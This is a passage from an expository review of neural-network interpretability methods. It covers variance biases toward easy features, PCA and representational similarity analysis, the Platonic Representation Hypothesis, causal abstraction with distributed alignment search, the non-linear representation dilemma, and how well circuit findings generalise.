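Network A no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), and Network B no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), so no function, linear or otherwise, can fully convert one set of activations into the other. In both networks, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in the activations, although these units do nothing except compute XOR. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value.

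To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that the sixteen possible patterns of the four relevant bits could explain, however the network had combined them. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. They could do this analysis only because they knew which four bits mattered.

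Similar biases appeared in transformers and image models, but not always in the same direction. Some convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest image property to learn. ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, favoured shape, the hardest. Dropout with the Adam optimiser gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training. In transformers that answered several questions in sequence, earlier answers tended to explain more variance. Because so many factors affect these biases, researchers can't simply apply a standard correction for difficulty.

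### What principal components leave out

These biases affect any method that treats variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a layer's axes with new ones, ordered by how much of the variance lies along each. Researchers often plot only the first two. In the 32-bit network, such a plot showed two tight clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had almost no visible effect. Anyone who relied on the plot would conclude the network was doing something much simpler than it was.

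Some of the methods in earlier sections share this weakness. Reading vectors are principal components, so although choosing the texts carefully removes many irrelevant differences between activations, the largest remaining difference will still dominate. Leaving out a feature that explains 5% of the variance increases an SAE's squared reconstruction error by only about 5% of the variance, which may be less than the penalty for including the feature. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test SAEs, so this is a prediction from the SAE's training objective.

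Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. The 32-bit network had only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its penultimate layer could affect its behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that interventions don't automatically correct the bias, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to intervene on. The whole field would then probably study the features that are easiest to detect, which they compare to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight.

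### Comparing networks with representational similarity analysis

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or a network and a brain, represent the same things. The systems may have different numbers of units and no shared axes, so researchers can't compare them unit by unit. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, a researcher gives both systems the same inputs, measures the distance between each system's activations for every pair of inputs, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. Rotating one system's activations doesn't change the result, because rotation preserves distances.

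The two XOR networks provide a small example. These are the squared distances between their activations for each pair of inputs:

| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |

The average distance in both columns is 1. Where A is above average, B is below it by the same amount, so the correlation is −1. By this measure the two networks are as different as possible, although they give the same answer to every input. The fact checker and the language detector, by contrast, had identical activations, so their correlation would be 1 even though their outputs differed.

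Trained networks show milder versions of both effects. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that had learned an easy task, a hard task or both. Networks that had learned both looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy task, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

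*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025), which Lampinen and colleagues cite in support, shows mathematically that either kind of similarity can change without the other in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. If we multiply one hidden unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, every output stays the same, but that unit now dominates the distances between activations. Changing only the hidden layer's outgoing weights changes the outputs but not the distances.

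Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by how well its activations predict brain activity. They treat the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the upper limit for a model. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a network that had learned only easy tasks matched networks that had learned hard tasks better than those networks matched each other. It would therefore have passed this test without being able to do any of the hard tasks.

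### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Networks can represent the same thing in different ways, but their representations are surprisingly often similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and both depend on the same world.

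Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether the networks represented the same items as most alike. Suppose a vision model places a photo of a dog closest to photos of a wolf and a fox, while a language model places the dog's caption closest to the captions for the wolf and a cat. The models share one of the two nearest neighbours, so that item scores 0.5. The average over all items is the overall score for the two models, which lies between 0 and 1.

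Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models, even though many of these models had learned from only text or only images. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16. With ten neighbours per item in a collection of a thousand, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, so 0.16 can be far above chance even though the models don't share most neighbours. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and full agreement is noise or a real difference. The score also depends on the size of the collection. In a small one, a dog's neighbours may be any other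 dogs, while in a very large one they would have to be dogs of the same breed in the same pose.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different networks' representations would become more alike. Fewer representations can support many tasks than one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes large ones less likely to find complicated alternatives.

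Huh and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some networks learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together. The best such network makes the dot product of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39. If each event has exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do. A network trained on pictures and another trained on captions, if their dot products match this quantity, should therefore learn the same similarities. In practice, arranging colours by how often they occur together in images gives roughly the same layout as arranging them by their use in text, and both resemble human judgements of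 which colours are alike. The calendar circle that Prieto and colleagues found in a compressed network also came from such co-occurrences.

Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. When they used more detailed captions, agreement between vision and language models rose, as their argument predicts. They also accept that networks built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all.

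Lampinen and colleagues offer a less optimistic explanation for convergence, that all of these networks strongly represent the features that are easiest to learn. Two networks could then look alike while differing in the harder features that matter for some of their behaviour, so they would have converged on only part of reality, and perhaps not the most important part. The paper also mentions a more optimistic possibility, that efficiency, the demands of behaviour and the dynamics of learning leave capable systems few other ways to represent the world.

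*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reverses the reasoning of Huh and colleagues to derive another test, this time using brains. If scale, competence and training on several kinds of data push models towards an ideal representation, and brains share that representation, then models with more of these advantages should match brain activity more closely. This pattern would support the hypothesis but not rule out convergence on easy features, which brains may also represent most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a bias towards easy features could explain why models with very different architectures match brain data about equally well.

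A more informative test compares what representations do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) represents each word by the vector that, at a chosen layer, most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. For an image classifier, it does the same with the classes. The arrangement of these vectors depends on how activations affect the output, not on how much variance each feature explains. The paper finds that the vectors of vision and language models mostly agree after a single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words.

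They then took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one image region inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model reported, and only in that region. Unlike a similarity score, this result shows that a direction from one model can have the corresponding effect in another. But the experiment concerns words and visible objects, for which text and images overlap most, so it provides less support for convergence on abstract features such as honesty, or on the steps by which models solve hard problems.

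In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study that stitched together image networks trained on different collections of photographs and found that the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Like a probe, a stitching layer may learn some of the task itself. A 2022 study avoided this problem by using distances to a shared set of examples instead of a trained layer, and was able to connect an encoder for one language to a decoder for another.

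### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted, shows how little observation could reveal in the worst case. A simplified version of a scheme that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 works with ordinary arithmetic. To encrypt a bit m, choose a secret odd number p and two random whole numbers, r and q, with r small, and compute

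c = m + 2r + pq.

Decrypting c means dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). If p is 101, the bit 1 becomes 714 when r = 3 and q = 7, and 510 when r = 2 and q = 5.

Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,224. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so the decrypted result is 0, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 364,140, which leaves a remainder of 35. This is odd, so the decrypted result is 1, the correct result for 1 AND 1. These two operations and the constant 1 are enough to build any logical function, but the remainders grow with each step, and full schemes need additional methods to limit that growth. A machine could calculate the hard feature in the 32-bit network by adding four encrypted bits. An observer without the key would see large numbers that changed each time, even for the same input.

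Pimentel and colleagues' theorem still applies here, because someone with the key can recover everything. But no linear probe would find the bits, and PCA and RSA would mostly describe the random numbers. Lampinen and colleagues also conclude that a system could combine its parts systematically, as in binding a word to a role, without any visible trace of those parts in its activations. The parts would appear only after the right decoding, but a complicated enough decoder could also extract them from a code that gave every sentence an arbitrary pattern.

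Lampinen and colleagues don't think that trained networks are this opaque. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar computational demands push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats. Training also reaches some solutions much more easily than others. Separately trained systems are often similar, which may be evidence of these constraints, although some of the similarities could also arise because the systems converge on easy features.

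A feature can escape notice even if it isn't encrypted. In the 32-bit network, a linear probe trained to find the hard feature in the penultimate layer would have succeeded. But a researcher who didn't know the task would first have to guess which property to probe for, and there are 35,960 ways to choose four inputs out of 32.

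## Does intervening on activations show which algorithm a network runs?

A probe can find a feature, and an intervention can show that the output depends on it, but neither shows the steps a network takes to reach its answer. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about those steps. Researchers propose an algorithm, swap parts of the network's activations between runs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

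### Predicting the effect of a swap

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. Given four items a, b, c and d, the task is to say whether (a=b) equals (c=d). For (1, 1, 2, 3) the answer is "false", because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. For (4, 5, 6, 7) it is "true", because neither pair matches.

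The obvious algorithm works out a=b and c=d separately, then answers "true" if the two results match. To test whether a network runs it, a researcher chooses a base input, say (1, 1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6, 6). In the source, a=b is false. Using that value in the base run makes both intermediate values false, which changes the algorithm's answer from "false" to "true". A network that runs this algorithm must change its answer in the same way when the researcher copies the activations that hold the value of a=b from the source run into the base run.

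A different algorithm might store only the first item, a, and compute everything else in one step. It gives the same answers as the first algorithm on all ordinary inputs, but the two can differ after a swap. Suppose the source is (4, 4, 6, 7). Since a=b is true in both runs, the first algorithm still answers "false" after the swap. In the second algorithm, the swap replaces the base's first item with 4, which changes (1, 1, 2, 3) to (4, 1, 2, 3). Neither pair matches now, so it answers "true".

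Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network that runs the first algorithm. In a version adapted from theirs, which works for whole numbers up to 100, the first layer has four units:

max(0, a−b), max(0, b−a), max(0, c−d), max(0, d−c).

Let x be the sum of the first two units and y the sum of the last two. The later layers calculate |x − y| − 0.99(x + y) and answer "false" if the result is positive. The base (1, 1, 2, 3) produces the activation (0, 0, 0, 1), which scores 0.01, so the answer is "false". The source (4, 5, 6, 6) produces (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying its first two units into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores −1.98, so the answer changes to "true".

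An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables in a way that respects interventions:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the matching intervention ω(i).

In the hand-built network, τ maps the first two units to a=b if they are equal. The equation must hold for every intervention the researcher allows, including no intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary inputs.

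### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Let p be 1 if a=b and −1 if not, and define q the same way for c=d. A layer with two units might store these values as (p − q, p + q), with the network answering "true" whenever the second unit isn't zero. The base run then has the activation (2, 0) and the source run has (−2, 0). Copying the first unit from the source into the base gives (−2, 0), and copying the second gives (2, 0). The second unit is zero both times, so the network answers "false", although the algorithm predicts "true".

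The swap works if we first change coordinates. The first coordinate, p, is half the sum of the two units, and the second, q, is half the result of subtracting the first unit from the second. The activation (2, 0) therefore becomes (1, −1). Replacing p with the source's value gives (−1, −1). Changing back gives the activation (0, −2), and the network outputs "true". This change of coordinates is a 45-degree rotation, apart from a difference in scale.

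The alignment map is the function that changes the coordinates. It must be invertible so that the researcher can swap values in the new coordinates and then return to the network's own. Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable map automatically. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes DAS as a search for a rotation that places each of the algorithm's variables in its own subspace.

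The researcher first decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. DAS then starts with an arbitrary rotation and a large set of base and source inputs. For each pair, it makes a swap in the algorithm and the corresponding swap in the network, then measures the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to raise this probability, while the network's weights stay fixed. Training rewards only the right outputs after swaps and does not separately check how the network itself would use the chosen coordinates.

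The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which researchers calculate on pairs that they didn't use to train the map:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ all swaps tested.

If the network gives the predicted answer after 930 of 1,000 swaps, IIA is 93%. For hierarchical equality, guessing would score about 50% if both answers were equally common. In the paper that introduced DAS, researchers couldn't match the equality algorithm to groups of individual units in a trained network, but they could after rotating a layer's activations.

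### Matching any algorithm to any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

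1. It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with texts of finite length.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

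These conditions are fairly weak. The second is the assumption behind Pimentel and colleagues' theorem about probes. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may have tokens that no activation makes the most probable, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof uses the fact that a network's inputs produce only scattered points in its activation space. The alignment map can treat these points separately from all the others.

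The map converts the activations that inputs produce into new coordinates, each of which is enough on its own to identify the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. One coordinate can then represent whether a=b, since the input determines the answer. The remaining coordinates still identify the input, so they keep all the information that later steps of the algorithm need.

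A swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into an activation, and it can be defined to give one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that at least one such activation exists, and because small changes to it won't change the answer, there are infinitely many. Each combination can therefore have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible. Repeating the construction layer by layer completes the proof.

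Such a map works like a lookup table. For the base (1, 1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 4, 6, 7), the equality algorithm predicts "false" and the algorithm that stores the first item predicts "true". One map can send the swapped coordinates to an activation that makes the network output "false", and another map can send them to an activation that makes it output "true". The same network therefore counts as an implementation of both algorithms, although the swap was supposed to distinguish them.

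Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in other ways. But the test can't rule out any algorithm if they allow every map, whereas earlier work had shown only that several algorithms can fit one network.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest assigned individual units to variables, the next was linear, and the most complex were reversible neural networks, whose layers can run backwards.

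They first trained a three-layer MLP on hierarchical equality until it was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA for the equality algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The drop could mean that the network had changed the format of the separate values of a=b and c=d, or that it had finished with them and the non-linear map was recalculating them. In an untrained MLP with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80% IIA.

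Sutter and colleagues tested the language models on indirect object identification, with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Here the giver, Kristi, was named second, so the answer is "Juana". If we replace the variable's value with the one from a prompt where the giver was named first, the answer should become "Kristi".

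Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia suite with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in randomly initialised models of every size. After full training, only the two larger models could do the task, yet the maps could still match the algorithm to the smaller ones, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the small models' activations had become too similar by the end of training for the map to separate them easily.

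The results for untrained models go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They also show a weakness in IIA. Swapping a value between a run and itself changes nothing, because the map and its inverse cancel out, so an untrained network still gives its usual answer, right or wrong. This means a network that fails the task can't satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, even if it scores 100% on swaps between different inputs. Researchers should therefore always report the network's ordinary accuracy alongside IIA.

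In the largest model, simpler maps worked better as training proceeded. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with eight layers had close to perfect IIA throughout, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Simpler maps also gradually improved as the equality network trained. This suggests that training puts the relevant information in a form that is easier to manipulate, although the change was not visible with the most complex maps.

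### Complexity and generalisation

One reply to the dilemma is to prefer the simplest map that works well. The theorem no longer guarantees a match if the map's complexity is limited, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. If a linear map scores 85% and a two-layer map scores 98%, the network may use a non-linear code, or the two-layer map may be computing part of the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers working on probes never settled the same question.

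Hewitt and Liang added a control for probes, and Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts adapted it to causal abstraction in 2024. An untrained copy of the network is another useful control. In the Pythia experiments, an eight-layer map does as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, so a match found with it is uninformative. Linear maps don't find a match in the untrained model, so a match found with one is more informative. However, linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

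A second reply is that a map which merely looks up answers should fail on new inputs. Ordinary test data are not enough to detect such a map, because the test inputs resemble the training inputs and a flexible map can learn patterns that apply to both. Sutter and colleagues calculated IIA on inputs they had not used for training, and some maps still scored 100% on random models.

But in a harder test, where the training and test prompts contained different names, the map failed and IIA was low. If the map had isolated a variable for who is giving, it should have worked whatever the person's name was. Tests that change incidental details like this can expose a bad map in practice. They don't contradict the theorem, because the map in the proof covers every possible input, including all the names, but they do limit which maps a researcher can find from a finite set of examples. A failure also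 counts against only the map tested, and another map might match the same algorithm to the same network and work for new names.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They connect it to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if running a program only requires some mapping from a system's physical states to the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the mapping is unrestricted.

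Geiger and colleagues define a system as implementing an algorithm if a researcher can translate the system into new variables, using an invertible function from some permitted class, and then group these variables to obtain the algorithm. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which functions are permitted.

They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality that has two intermediate units. The first calculates a=b. The second calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No unit calculates c=d, but c=d is true exactly when the two units agree, so we can translate their values into a=b and c=d and back. For the base input (1, 1, 2, 3), the units are "true" and "false", so a=b is true and c=d is false. If we change a=b to "false", keep c=d the same and translate back, the units become "false" and "true", and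 the output changes to "true" as the algorithm predicts.

Many people would deny that this circuit runs the equality algorithm, since the first unit normally has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that it does, in a minimal sense. The translation specifies exactly how to control the circuit with the algorithm's variables, and we can use it to work out what would happen if any of them had been different. If causal explanation consists in this, as interventionist philosophers hold, then explaining one fixed behaviour requires nothing more.

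Geiger and colleagues' approach to representation can't rule out the strange translations, because it depends on which translations are already permitted. On their approach, an internal state inherits its content from the algorithm. A state represents a=b if it plays the role of that variable, and it can then meet Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation. If every network implements every algorithm, this approach also gives every network far too many representations.

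Misrepresentation creates a further difficulty. Suppose a network that checks whether two inputs are equal treats one unequal pair as equal. It only approximately implements the equality algorithm, but it exactly implements a version with an exception for that pair, and under that version its answer is correct. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. To call the answer an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well.

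Geiger and colleagues justify that preference by the purpose of explanations. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child learns hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with arrows. This prediction depends on whether she assigns the new items to the same internal variables as the old ones. A translation foreign to how she processes things gives no reason to expect that she will.

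They cite some evidence that this works for language models. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables in models that judged, for example, whether a price lay between two numbers. These variables helped predict whether the models would succeed on variations of the task, such as using prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

In this reply, Geiger and colleagues concede that implementation, as they define it, can be trivial, and they ask for more from an explanation. That seems right to us, but it doesn't identify a good map in advance. Researchers have to test a map's predictions on new inputs, and Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task. They also overstate how hard it is to learn the maps in the theorem. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them, but this fits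 only the algorithm that stores the first item, for which IIA stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. For the other algorithms, the learned maps reached nearly perfect IIA.

Another option is to avoid proposing an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a match with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and instead ask whether two networks run the same algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then compare how similar the activations are. If a network is at least as similar to the other network as to its own variants, the two probably share an algorithm, and the score is close to 1.

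They tested this on transformers that they had hand-coded to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. The sorting procedures averaged a similarity score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits, scored 0.13 across families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method doesn't identify which algorithm a network runs. It also still depends on an assumption about format, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into the other's.

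### Linear maps and the subspace illusion

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps, and the theorem doesn't apply to these either. A rotation of a 16-unit layer has only 120 adjustable numbers, too few to store an arbitrary answer for every pair of runs. It can still give a variable several coordinates, so it can handle the circle of weekdays. The main drawback is that it would miss codes like the magnitude code in GRUs. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, which makes the restriction reasonable for now. But researchers who consider only linear maps can't cite the absence of non-linear matches as evidence that representations are linear.

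Linear maps can also mislead researchers about how a network works. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping activations within a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

A hypothetical fact checker shows how this can happen. In one layer, the first unit is 2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones, but later layers don't use it. The second unit is zero for every sentence, although changing it would affect later layers. The network classifies sentences by a separate route, which scores true sentences 1 and false ones −1. It prints TRUE if this score plus the second unit is positive.

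If the base is a true sentence and the source is a false one, their activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Copying either unit alone from source to base leaves the output unchanged, because nothing reads the first unit and the second is always zero. But if DAS selects the diagonal direction (1, 1), replacing the base's component along it with the source's gives (0, −2). The total is now 1 − 2 = −1, so the network outputs FALSE. The reverse swap turns FALSE into TRUE, and swaps between two sentences with the same truth value have no effect. IIA is therefore 100%, even though the network does not use this layer to classify sentences as true or false. The swap changes the output because it transfers the difference between the sentences from a unit that nothing reads to one that is normally zero.

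Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied the same year. They argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions that don't affect later layers, and that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method. Whether an effect counts as an illusion also depends on how one defines causation. Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers.

The reply has some merit, because genuine distributed codes can look the same. In the two-unit equality network, the base and source also had the activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), neither unit had an effect on its own, and the successful swap also produced (0, −2). But the equality network produces (0, −2) without intervention whenever neither pair matches, while no sentence produces it in the fact checker. A researcher can therefore check whether activations after a swap resemble those that real inputs produce.

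That check may not catch a related problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that uses a subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", with an added unit that records the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the model. An alignment map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping in "woman" for "man" changes "is" to "are". Both directions vary normally from sentence to sentence, so neither is silent, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example. In experiments with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, DAS found such combinations in a grammatical agreement task and in two-digit addition.

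In the gender example, the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the false match. Without any intervention, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", while an algorithm that chose the verb by gender would continue it with "are". The mistake would be harder to notice if the proposed algorithm gave the right answer to every ordinary input and was wrong only about how the model reached it.

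## How far does a causal claim about a representation reach?

Suppose an intervention has passed every check described so far: the alignment map is linear, the activations after the swap look natural, and the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researcher has then shown that changing certain activations in one model changes its answers to the tested prompts. Many published claims go further. They describe *the* circuit for a task or *the* features of a layer, and suggest that the finding will hold for untested prompts and models.

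### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. They tested every possible circuit in it by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

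They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. A unit can have more than one reading. For example, a unit that adds two inputs has an activation of 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). It is an OR gate if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Later units rule out some readings, but the 85 circuits still had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

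Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for units that matched the gates. Both algorithms had matches with an IIA of 100%, 159 in total. Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on unrestricted alignment maps to make rival algorithms fit, but here assigning small groups of units to gates was enough.

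As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one reading. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. They also come from tiny networks trained on a single task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

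### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method learns which connections to keep and penalizes reusing those from an earlier circuit. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With the rest of the model switched off, each circuit chose the right name over the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

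After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone were enough for over 90% accuracy, and a chain of just three connections, from the input through one MLP and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. None of these three was individually necessary, since cutting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%.

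Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is one of many ways the model can do the task. They argue that the rival circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup components that take over only after damage. Their results don't fully establish this second claim. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy fell to 46.2%. If the two circuits were independent routes to the answer, the second should have kept working. A search that can choose among some 32,500 connections may also assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model uses differently, much as a flexible probe can learn a task by itself.

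There are fewer rival explanations when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behavior. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their connections in the first group and 34% in the second. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they gave their small networks more to do.

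### New prompts and other tasks

A circuit that works on one set of prompts may not describe the whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, the subject matter or the number of items. They found a circuit for each variant, tested it on the other variants, and measured how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it recovered. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did.

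One task was to remember what is in which box. A prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask the model to complete a sentence about what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred less well the further apart the two positions were, so a researcher who tested only the first few positions would have underestimated the decline.

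Combining the variants into one dataset doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit that scores well on the mixture can still contain two separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed box questions with addition, the search returned a single circuit that scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on addition, even though the circuit found for each task alone had failed on the other task's prompts.

Conversely, a circuit found for one task can matter almost as much for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models, then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, found with the most common search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single MLP neurons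 were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

Li and Subramani also compared two methods of searching for circuits. On the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

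A claim about other models needs separate evidence too. Sun and Toneva suggest using their similarity score to decide when a small model can stand in for a large one. On indirect object identification, the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters scored as equivalent, so interpreting the smaller one might be enough. But the scores between Pythia and GPT-2 were low, which shows that the equivalence doesn't extend to every model that can do the task.

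Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that an intervention score is an average over particular distributions of inputs and interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, swapping each variable with 10% probability is a milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Chance also limits what a score can show. If the number of swaps, n, is fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within

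√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An IIA of 93% on 1,000 swaps is then accurate to within 4.3 points at 95% confidence. A researcher who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also supplies. But no interval covers prompts from outside the stated distribution.

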